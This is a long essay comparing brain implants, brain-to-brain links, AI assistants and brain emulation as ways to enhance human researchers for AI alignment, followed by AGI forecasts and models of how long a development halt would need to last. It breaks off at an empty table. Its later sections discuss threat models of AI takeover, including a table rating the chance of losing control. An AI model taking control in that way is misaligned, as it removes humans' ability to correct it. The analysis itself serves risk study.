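Nearly everyone who tests a brain-computer interface is severely paralysed. Surgeons usually place the electrodes in or near the motor cortex, which controls movement. When the user tries to move a finger or say a word, neurons there fire in a characteristic pattern, and software trained to recognise these patterns turns them into a letter, a speech sound or a cursor movement. The device can detect what the user is trying to do, but not ideas she hasn't begun to express.

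Elon Musk's company Neuralink had 21 users of its brain implant in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that American regulators had just allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, the type of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. The implant has over 1,000 electrodes (Fortune, 2024). The evidence from earlier devices also comes from very few people. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, found 15 studies of electrodes inside brain tissue, covering 29 cases in total.

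Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. Hitting one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second conveys ten bits per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's own figures of 8 to 10 bits per second for healthy people using a mouse and over 10 for its best user. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) adds that he reached this speed in his first week. These are a company's best results. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.9 bits per second for a man with 256 electrodes, though his were in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech.

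Implants that produce words are easier to compare with everyday communication. The table converts their speeds into bits by counting five characters per word and using Claude Shannon's estimate that English text carries about one bit per letter. The estimate is this low because a reader can guess much of what comes next.

| Activity | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
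| Typing with imagined finger movements, better of two users | 22 | 1.8 |
| Healthy person typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| Typing with Neuralink, best users | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, average in home use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Speech implant, fastest with a large vocabulary | 62 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 20 |

The first row comes from Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), which reports that the faster user got only 1.6 per cent of words wrong. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, provides the figures for smartphones, conversation and the 62-word record. It also lists 78 words per minute for a system that had only 1,024 words to choose from. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute.

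Card and colleagues report the most impressive result. A 45-year-old man with the nerve disease ALS used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He communicated almost two million words and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect and start the equipment, and then he could use it alone for up to 19 hours.

In copying tests, the system got more than 99 per cent of his words right at about 31 words per minute when he voiced them, and 96.5 per cent at 50 words per minute when he mouthed them silently. In everyday use, it got 53 per cent of his sentences completely right at the first attempt. This is a large gain for someone who can hardly speak, but a healthy person would lose speed and accuracy by using it.

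The hardware also still fails. Several threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of his brain within weeks, and 39% of the electrodes worked in the second patient (Popular Science, *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*). Neuralink says it has since improved the signal in 18 of the 20 people who received implants after the first patient. Its rival Synchron avoids open brain surgery by passing a mesh tube up through a vein in the neck. Ten people received the first version and used it to send messages and shop online. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that the company paused trials of the second version in November because of a cable fault.

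Much faster devices may be on the way. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026) report over 200 bits per second for an implant from Paradromics, another rival. They estimate about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the surface of the brain and 1 for devices in blood vessels. But the 200 bits per second come from a test on sheep, in which software identified the tones researchers had played. The figure measures how much information the electrodes can pick up, and the sheep didn't have to decide anything. In September 2026, Paradromics (2026) announced that its first human participant had used the implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone in her own words.

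### Why a faster connection doesn't make a better thinker

After Neuralink's second operation, Musk predicted that its devices would beat the speed record "by orders of magnitude". Even if they do, users may have little information to send. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, compared activities including typing, speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube, and found that people do all of them at roughly 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure counts a typist's choice of key, because it changes the text, but not blinks or small differences in how hard the typist presses.

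The senses take in far more than ten bits per second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* estimates that the six million cone cells in one eye each pass on about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. So the brain seems to reduce around a billion bits per second to ten, and an implant that could carry 200 bits of decisions per second would have only ten to carry.

Zheng and Meister's figure measures only what changes the outcome of a task, not how much processing goes on inside the brain. A physicist who thinks hard for an hour and then writes down one equation has produced almost no bits by this measure. The figure does suggest that the speed of the brain's output seldom limits thinking. Suppose a mathematician spends a month, or 160 working hours, on a proof and then types it up in 5,000 words. At 40 words per minute the typing takes about two hours, so an implant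 that made it instantaneous would save her little more than 1 per cent of her working time that month.

An implant that sent information into the brain could let a computer do part of a person's thinking. This would require a program whose output is useful to neurons, and Benson-Tilsen argues in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that nobody knows how to write one. To help with a half-formed idea, the program would have to use the brain's own format for thoughts, which nobody has deciphered.

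Some implants improve a mental ability. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a structure important for forming memories, in a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. They identified the patterns that went with successful remembering and played them back. Performance on memory tests rose by about a third. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the treatment may have restored some of what the patients had lost. Nobody has shown that it would help someone with a good memory.

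A healthy volunteer would also be taking risks for very little benefit. Erler and Müller list bleeding, infection, scarring and brain damage among the dangers of implants, and using a mouse and keyboard carries none of these risks.

### Linking brain regions, or two brains

If nobody can program a computer to help neurons think, other neurons might be able to help instead. Benson-Tilsen proposes putting electrodes into several regions of one brain and connecting them to each other, so that the regions exchange more signals than their natural wiring allows. The neurons would have to learn on their own how to use the new connections, as they do during childhood.

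His evidence that this would help comes from anatomy. White matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, makes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and about half of a human's. Cabling takes up space and uses energy, so this much of it is unlikely to have evolved unless communication between distant regions mattered a great deal. The difference is suggestive, but bigger brains need proportionately more cabling just to keep the same regions connected, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with intelligence. Metal wires and optical fibres are faster than nerve fibres and thinner for the same capacity, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that they use energy about as efficiently.

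Today's devices fall far short of this plan. Benson-Tilsen estimates that current implants have under 10,000 connections and thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably take over a million. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, so it would need roughly a thousand times as many. The electrodes would also have to write to the brain, while most of Neuralink's work so far has been on reading from it.

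Electrodes currently kill more neurons than they record from. If, for illustration, each one killed a hundred, a million electrodes would kill 100 million neurons. That is only about 0.1 per cent of the brain's total, but the losses would be concentrated in the regions the surgeon was trying to improve. Natural connections also carry signals back to the sending neuron, which may be important for learning. An electrode that only passes signals forward would not provide this feedback.

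A link between two people's brains might need only a hundredth as many connections, close to the number existing implants offer. It would be faster than speech, and it might give one person access to hunches that the other couldn't put into words. Benson-Tilsen thinks it's worth trying for that reason, but he isn't sure it would make either person much better at hard philosophical problems, since two people who talk already share most of what they can express.

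Experiments on people have been very simple. In 2019 Linxing Jiang and colleagues connected the brains of three people at a time, without surgery, to play a game like Tetris. Two of them could see the whole screen and decided whether a falling block should turn. A computer read each decision from electrodes on the scalp and passed it to the third player through a magnetic pulse, which that player saw as a flash of light. Five groups made the correct move about 81 per cent of the time. Each message was a single yes or no, and speaking it aloud would have been easier.

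### Whether people with AI do better than AI alone

An AI assistant needs no surgery, and hundreds of millions of people already use one. Erler and Müller would count it as enhancement in the strict sense only if it changed how the person's own mind works, so they propose the wider term "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves mental performance. Augmentation is enough for alignment research, as long as the person contributes something the AI couldn't supply on its own.

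Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in the largest review so far, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about 74 per cent of those working without help. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

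Combining people with AI brought a gain where the people were better than the AI to begin with, but made things worse where the AI was better. The combination also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results concerned creation.

A person who has the final say over a good AI's answers can make them less accurate. Suppose an AI answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 26 per cent of the questions. The pair would score 98 per cent if the person could always tell who was right, but only 85 per cent, less than the AI alone, if she chose at random. To beat the AI, she has to pick the right answer in more than 69 per cent of the disagreements. If the AI were right 99 per cent of the time, that threshold would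 rise to 96 per cent.

Ethan Goh and colleagues found something similar in 2024, when they gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Members of the public used AI even less effectively. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases, but people who consulted the same models named one in under 35 per cent, no better than a control group. Many of those using the models left out important symptoms or didn't follow the advice.

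People achieve more with newer AI models, but often still less than the models achieve alone. In early 2026, researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio reported a study in which beginners worked through biology problems on a computer with help from leading 2025 models. These beginners were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models often did even better on their own.

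People remain necessary where the work is physical. The research group Active Site had 153 beginners attempt a series of tasks in a real biology laboratory, some of them using AI models from mid-2025. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to OpenAI's own figures, people also still have to rescue AI agents on longer research tasks.

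People and AI can do better together than people alone if the work is divided sensibly. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system marked suspicious areas on breast scans and sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans, and two read the others. The clinics found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

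People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it. METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported in February 2026 that the original programmers now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR distrusted this estimate because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for an experiment.

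### What happened in chess

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The following year he beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computers. A month later they played a match in which both could consult a computer, and it ended 3–3. Both players used the computers to catch tactical mistakes, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

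In 2005 an online chess tournament was open to any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs knew when to trust each program and which positions to examine more deeply. Garry Kasparov concluded that working well with the machine mattered more than the strength of the person or the machine.

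That skill lost its value as programs improved. Today's engines are so strong that a grandmaster who overrules one is usually wrong. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, nearly every game between the leading players ends in a draw. Human help remained useful to engines for perhaps fifteen or twenty years after they overtook the best human player.

In alignment research, unlike in chess, somebody has to decide what counts as success, and people could go on deciding this after AI became better at everything else. But choosing a goal is a separate task from finding solutions, so the history of chess gives no reason to expect that people working with AI would keep finding better solutions than AI alone.

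### Whether relying on AI weakens skills

A person who uses AI may also contribute less to the partnership each year. The best-known evidence is a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four clinics in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. Working without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

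Hamsa Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised experiment on nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Students who practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems. When they later took an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers. Those students did 127 per cent better in practice and scored about the same on the exam as the control group.

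Adults learning something new face the same danger. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment for Anthropic in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and they weren't significantly faster. Those who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

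In a more famous experiment, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT measured brain activity while 54 people wrote essays. This is much weaker evidence, since only 18 of them came back for the session in which the AI users had to write without AI.

Professional Go players show that AI can also raise unaided skill. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human decisions changed little for decades, then improved noticeably after AlphaGo beat the best players in 2016 and 2017. Players, who now studied with AI but knew they would have to play without it, also began to try more new moves.

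So a good deal depends on whether people use AI to learn or to avoid learning. Erler and Müller mention a proposal for an AI moral adviser that would question its user, as Socrates would, until she had thought the matter through. The Turkish experiment suggests that such a design could protect people's skills. But answering questions is slower than being given the answer, so researchers in a race would be tempted to switch the questioning off.

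Losing some skills hardly matters, and few people regret that calculators have made them worse at long division. Losing the skills needed to check an AI's work is more worrying. A researcher who has always let AI find the flaws in an argument may not notice when it leaves one out.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would remove the slow human half of the team by making it digital too. It takes three steps:

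1. Scan a brain in enough detail to record every neuron and its connections. With present methods this means cutting a dead brain into very thin slices and photographing each slice under an electron microscope.
2. Turn the images into a model that specifies how each neuron responds to signals and how its connections change.
3. Run the model on a computer, with a real or simulated body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

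Researchers have completed the first step only for small animals. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the roughly 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections in an adult fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped more than 500 million connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, after recording the activity of many of the same neurons in the living mouse. A map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain, which is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would take up 1.7 million petabytes.

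Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a computer model in 2024. They treated all the neurons as identical simple units and estimated the strength of each link from the number of connections. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouth to feed. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. But separate software controlled the detailed movements, so the behaviour didn't come from the brain map alone.

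Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle to brain emulation. In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a mouse's cortex, with nine million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Simulating one second of brain activity took about half a minute. The team had no complete map of a mouse's cortex, so it used statistics to fill in the wiring. The simulation therefore behaves like mouse cortex in general and contains no particular mouse's memories.

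The second step is the hardest, as the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows. Scientists have had a map of its 302 neurons since 1986, but nobody has yet built an emulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect each other or how experience changes them.

Benson-Tilsen divides what happens in a neuron into fast processes, which take less than a second, and slow ones, which take more than about five seconds. Scientists partly understand the fast ones but know little about the slow ones, which he considers necessary for the kind of thinking that matters here. Most people working on emulation leave the slow ones aside because the fast ones are difficult enough.

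Storing a brain's memories for an emulation would be easy. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* cites an upper limit of about 10<sup>14</sup> connections at 5 bits each, or roughly 60 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard disks. But biologists still disagree about what preserves a memory, which can last for eighty years even though the cell replaces the proteins in a connection within days or weeks. An emulation that included only the brain's fast processes might answer a question as the original person would have, but be unable to learn anything from the conversation, which would make it a poor researcher.

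Researchers would also find it hard to tell whether they had succeeded. Running a whole emulation to see whether it thinks would be extremely expensive, and testing one part requires knowing how accurately it has to behave.

### Enhanced person or another kind of AI

Some people regard emulation as human enhancement because it copies a human mind. A perfect emulation of a kind and careful scientist would have her memories and her concern for others. Like any digital mind, it could also be duplicated and sped up, so a thousand copies running at ten times normal speed would do 10,000 years of her work in a year. If she worked on alignment, this would be the largest gain anyone has proposed for a human mind.

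The same advantages lead others to group emulation with AI. Whoever owned the computers could copy an emulated scientist without asking her, or keep altering the copies until one obeyed. Even if every copy kept her values, others might struggle to restrain a group that controlled thousands of fast, loyal scientists.

An incomplete emulation would be worse, because partial success could be a major advance towards AGI, as Benson-Tilsen warns. If researchers worked out how the cortex learns before they could copy the parts of the brain that make people care about each other, an AI company could build the learning method into its next model. That model would have human-like ability without human motives. The argument that enhanced people start out with human motives therefore applies to emulation only if the copy is very accurate, and researchers would make many inaccurate copies before they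 made an accurate one.

The three routes, with the two kinds of brain link listed separately, compare as follows:

| Route | Largest gain shown so far | Largest gain proposed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant connected to a computer | Paralysed people move a cursor as fast as healthy mouse users and communicate at 62 words per minute with a large vocabulary | A merger of human minds with AI | People make decisions slowly, and nobody knows how to write software that helps neurons think |
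| Links between regions of one brain | None in people | A major increase in problem-solving ability | Over a million connections probably needed, under 10,000 available; electrodes kill neurons |
| Links between two brains | Groups of three shared yes-or-no decisions in a simple game | Some of the benefits of thinking with two brains | May add little to what people can already tell each other |
| AI assistants | People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations across 106 experiments | People and AI improve each other until they reach superintelligence together | People add less as AI improves, and may lose the skills to check it |
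| Brain emulation | A simple model of a fly's brain predicts some feeding and grooming | Thousands of fast copies of the best researchers | Unknown slow processes in neurons; partial success could produce dangerous AI |

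## Whether enhancement can arrive in time, and what that does to the risk

Genetic methods could produce the largest gains in human intelligence, but the children born through them would have to grow up before they could help with alignment, and AI may become dangerous first. The length of any halt in AI development would depend on the gap between when AI would otherwise become dangerous and when those children could help.

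### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of AGI range from the next few years to the last quarter of the century, partly because forecasters mean different things by it.

In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus predicted that a "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028. To qualify, a system must pass a few set tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. They predicted the "first general AI system" for October 2032. That system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and assemble a complicated model car.

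Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AGI sooner than that. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he gave a median date of 2029 and an 80 to 90 per cent chance that AGI arrives within ten years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI more strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on its panel gave such AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, said 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply a chance of only about 40 per cent by 2050. But the institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

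Benson-Tilsen gives the latest date. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), he put his median for AGI's arrival at about 2075, but warned that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take.

None of these definitions marks the point when a plan stops being useful. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* suggests using the point when AI dramatically changes the world, for instance because it could take over if misaligned. Plans that mature after that point are likely to be disrupted. That point could come before AGI by the institute's demanding definition, or some years after a system passes the Metaculus tests.

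### When enhanced researchers could start work

One participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* thinks $200 million to $1 billion could make strong enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years, by combining laboratory-made eggs with repeated editing, repeated selection or chromosome selection. That sum is 50 to 500 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give in its 2026 enhancement round. The estimate leaves out regulation, and few parents would use the technology at first.

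Another participant guesses that it will take about 50 years, though he calls this a wild guess. He expects researchers to wait until a lightly modified generation has grown up healthy before they attempt gains of 20 or 30 IQ points in the next one. He reasons that nobody can check in an embryo how healthy or intelligent the adult will be, so a project that skipped the wait would be experimenting on all its children at once.

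On the faster estimate, the first children could be born in 2032 and would be 20 in 2052. In the discussion of *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years from birth to research, because von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. Most scientists start later, so 2052 is an optimistic date even if the biology goes well.

The researchers would then need time to solve the problem. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen models alignment as ten stages of inquiry, each taking two years on average. Each stage needs the results of the one before, so more researchers wouldn't necessarily shorten the work. Under this model, the children born in 2032 would finish in about 2072.

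### How long a halt would have to last

| Forecast of AGI | Date | Age of the children born in 2032 | Delay needed for them to reach 20 | Delay needed for 20 years of work as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | 2028 | not yet born | 24 years | 44 years |
| Kokotajlo | 2029 | not yet born | 23 years | 43 years |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | 2032 | under 1 | 20 years | 40 years |
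| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | 15 | 5 years | 25 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | 18 | 2 years | 22 years |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | 2075 | 43 | none | none |

Without a halt, only the last forecast gives the children time to finish, with just three years to spare. If either of the institute's dates is right, they would be starting their careers at about the time AGI arrived. They might still help if superintelligence came much later than AGI. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. The survey was done before AI systems did any of the research on their successors, so the longer gaps look less likely now.

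In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown that would give the world an extra year or two. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Two more years could help with testing and existing alignment research. They would make a difference to whether enhanced children could contribute only if AGI was due around 2050 anyway. If Kokotajlo is right, a two-year delay would end before the first enhanced child was born.

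Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim otherwise, which is why they want a halt first. But a forty-year halt would have to outlast many changes of government and be very strict. Suppose AGI is three years away at today's pace of research. To delay it for the 25 years until the children are grown, the halt would have to slow research to about an eighth of that pace. To give them another twenty years to work, it would have to slow research to a fifteenth.

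A treatment for adults would shorten the schedule by twenty years, more than any plausible speedup of laboratory work. No existing treatment comes close to strong enhancement.

### Whether slow methods are still worth starting

Benson-Tilsen accepts that the children would be too late if AGI came within 15 years, but in *New cause area* he objects to giving AGI a more than 80 per cent chance of arriving that soon.

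His reasons go back to 2023. One common argument for early AGI is that developers are increasing computing power much faster than before, so they are quickly passing through the amounts AGI might require. TsviBT replies that this works only if every necessary input is growing as fast. He thinks AGI also needs new ideas about intelligence, and that the number of original thinkers is not growing as fast as computing power. Another argument is that no obvious obstacle remains. He answers that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nobody can see why it would fall, and that somebody has to know how to build it.

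He also thinks people overestimate how much language models understand because of how well the models talk. A person who talks sensibly about an advanced branch of mathematics can usually recognise its structures in a new setting and adapt them, but he argues that such talk isn't good evidence of that skill in a model trained on enormous amounts of text.

Three years later, the second and third points are weaker. Time horizons have grown from minutes to at least 16 hours, and AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic without a new theory of intelligence. His 2023 estimate of a 3 to 10 per cent chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years now looks much too low. But his present claim requires only a one-in-five chance that AGI takes longer than 15 years, and some well-informed people would put the chance higher. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, told Wiblin (2026) that AGI could easily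 be more than a decade away and that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

Even Kokotajlo gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AGI takes more than ten years. Whether that justifies work on enhancement depends on how much the work would achieve in those cases. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering the probability of each scenario and the difference an effort would make in it. If early AGI is four times as likely as late AGI, a project that helps only in the late case has to do four times as much good there to be as worthwhile as one that helps only in the early case.

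A field can neglect such projects even if its forecasts are right. Suppose every funder believes that AGI will probably come within ten years, and each therefore backs the best project for that case. TsviBT (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen) points out that projects for a later arrival then get nothing, although the first few million dollars might achieve a lot. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a discussion with the AI researcher Abram Demski, he also argues that people trying to reduce the risk put too much of their effort into plans for AGI within ten years.

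He has also estimated, in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, how much the risk falls if the enhancement method arrives five years earlier. If the chance of catastrophe from AGI is 5 per cent every year until someone solves alignment, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the total risk by 2.3 percentage points. With a yearly chance of 3 per cent, having it in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the total risk by 3.1 points. In the model, catastrophe is otherwise certain and the enhanced researchers always succeed if they have enough time, so the real benefit would be smaller. Even a half-point reduction would be well worth a few hundred million dollars, if the money really brought the date forward by five years.

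### AI first, then enhancement

Riccardo Zucco, replying to *New cause area*, would reverse the order. He thinks the priority should be a safe, aligned AI, which could then develop enhancement much faster and more safely than people could. He would still fund some enhancement work as a hedge.

If AI comes first, enhancement can't help with the most dangerous step, because people of ordinary intelligence will already have taken it. Benson-Tilsen told Zucco that extra resources were hardly helping alignment research. He also believes enhancement could do some good before the enhanced children grow up, by showing people they needn't risk everything on AGI to get a better future. That might strengthen support for a halt, though voters would have to prefer a benefit several decades away to one that AI companies promise within a few years.

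The fullest argument for not waiting decades comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching gives people a longer expected life than never launching if:

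(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97 per cent. Launching later could be better still if safety research lowers the danger in the meantime. Bostrom expects this research to go fastest once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

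In this model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, which corresponds to a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. During a 43-year halt, long enough for enhanced researchers, about two-thirds of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes. For the halt to be in their interest, it would have to nearly triple the chance that superintelligence goes well. That is impossible if the chance is already 50 per cent, but if it is 5 per cent, raising it to 15 would be enough. So people who share the pessimism of Yudkowsky and Soares could accept Bostrom's reasoning and still prefer to wait.

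Ordinary medicine could also reduce the number of deaths that come with delaying AGI. Bostrom imagines that people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, even without AGI. A 50-year postponement would then mean no more deaths among them than a ten-year postponement does today.

### What waiting does to other dangers

Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting only people alive today. If future generations count as well, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. McAleese compares that chance with the benefit of more time for alignment research.

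He uses Bostrom's distinction between two types of risk. A *state risk*, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, accumulates the longer people are exposed to it. A *step risk* comes all at once, when people take a dangerous step such as building the first superintelligence. Delay makes that step safer if researchers use the time well, but it prolongs exposure to every state risk. It also means people may have to face other step risks, such as new biological weapons, without an aligned superintelligence to help them.

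McAleese takes his figures from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, and natural risks are much smaller. Together these risks come to about 0.003 per cent a year. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, which is about 300 times as much. He writes that if state risks were the only other danger, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years.

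Engineered pandemics and other new technologies are a greater worry. Ord's figures for these add up to about 8 per cent this century, not far below his 10 per cent for AI. If the 8 per cent is spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.08 percentage points a year, so waiting would still reduce the total risk as long as alignment research lowered the risk from AI by more than that each year. But the danger may not be spread evenly, and research may slow down once the easier problems are solved. McAleese therefore opposes a delay of hundreds of years. He would rather slow all dangerous technologies together and speed up the protective ones.

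A long halt could also make AI more dangerous by leaving a *hardware overhang*, a stock of cheap, unused computing power. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million after 25 years. Many more groups could then break the halt, including some with no safety staff. A halt long enough to raise a generation of children would probably have to restrict chips as well as training.

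McAleese and Bostrom reach different conclusions mainly because they count different risks of waiting. Bostrom cites a rule from Binder that people should wait until the yearly percentage gain in the chance of success falls to the yearly chance of disaster from waiting. McAleese guesses that the chance of success is 50 per cent and rises by one point a year, so the first year's gain is 2 per cent (one point on 50). With these guesses, the rule favours waiting almost 50 years if the risk counted is existential and under 0.1 per cent a year, but launching at once if it is a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of death for each living person.

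Other choices matter nearly as much. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less for every year it lies in the future, the best policy in a simple version of Bostrom's model with the same numbers is to wait about 24 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best policy is once again to launch immediately. Such models help identify which assumptions matter, but they can't determine when to launch.

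### Eight combinations

The danger depends on three questions, and in principle any combination of answers is possible. Will AI progress keep accelerating without extra people or chips? Will AI become self-sufficient, able to keep running without human labour, before people know how to align it? And will strongly enhanced adults be at work before AI could take control? The entries below are judgements based on the arguments so far, not measurements.

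| AI accelerates | AI becomes self-sufficient | Enhancement first | Chance of losing control | Time left for correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Highest | Perhaps months before a takeover, none after it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | High, unless the enhanced researchers solve alignment before the acceleration starts | The years before it starts, and little afterwards |
| Yes | No | No | High, because nobody can check the AI's work | Some years, if workers notice the danger and refuse to help |
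| Yes | No | Yes | Moderate, with better overseers | Some years, and better use of them |
| No | Yes | No | Moderate, since people can study many AI generations first | Possibly decades before self-sufficiency, little after it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Lower, if enhanced people use the warning well | The same |
| No | No | No | Low for a sudden takeover, but people may still lose influence gradually | Decades |
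| No | No | Yes | Lowest, unless enhanced people make AI progress accelerate | Decades |

Acceleration mostly affects how much time people have before a serious mistake, and AI's self-sufficiency mostly affects whether they can recover from one. Enhancement would help people use the time they have, but it wouldn't give them more unless they used their enhanced abilities to slow AI down.

The answers also affect one another. Faster AI progress would probably solve robotics problems sooner and would leave less time for children to grow up, so the second row is very unlikely without a halt. Slow AI progress makes it easier for enhancement to come first, but also makes it less urgent, because ordinary researchers would also have decades to work.

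### A worked example

A rough calculation can show which of these things matters most to the value of enhancement. All the numbers are illustrations:

- The method is ready in 5 years, the children take 20 years to grow up, and they need 20 more to solve alignment, which makes 45 years.
- In each of those years there is a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives.
- If it arrives before they finish, it has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Ordinary alignment research never lowers this figure.
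- If they finish first, there is a 50 per cent chance that their solution works and removes the danger. Otherwise the danger stays at 50 per cent.

The chance that they finish in time is 0.95<sup>45</sup>, or about 10 per cent. The total risk is then:

50% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.95<sup>45</sup>) = 47.5%

Without enhancement it would be 50 per cent. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Chance of finishing in time | Total risk |
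|---|---|---|
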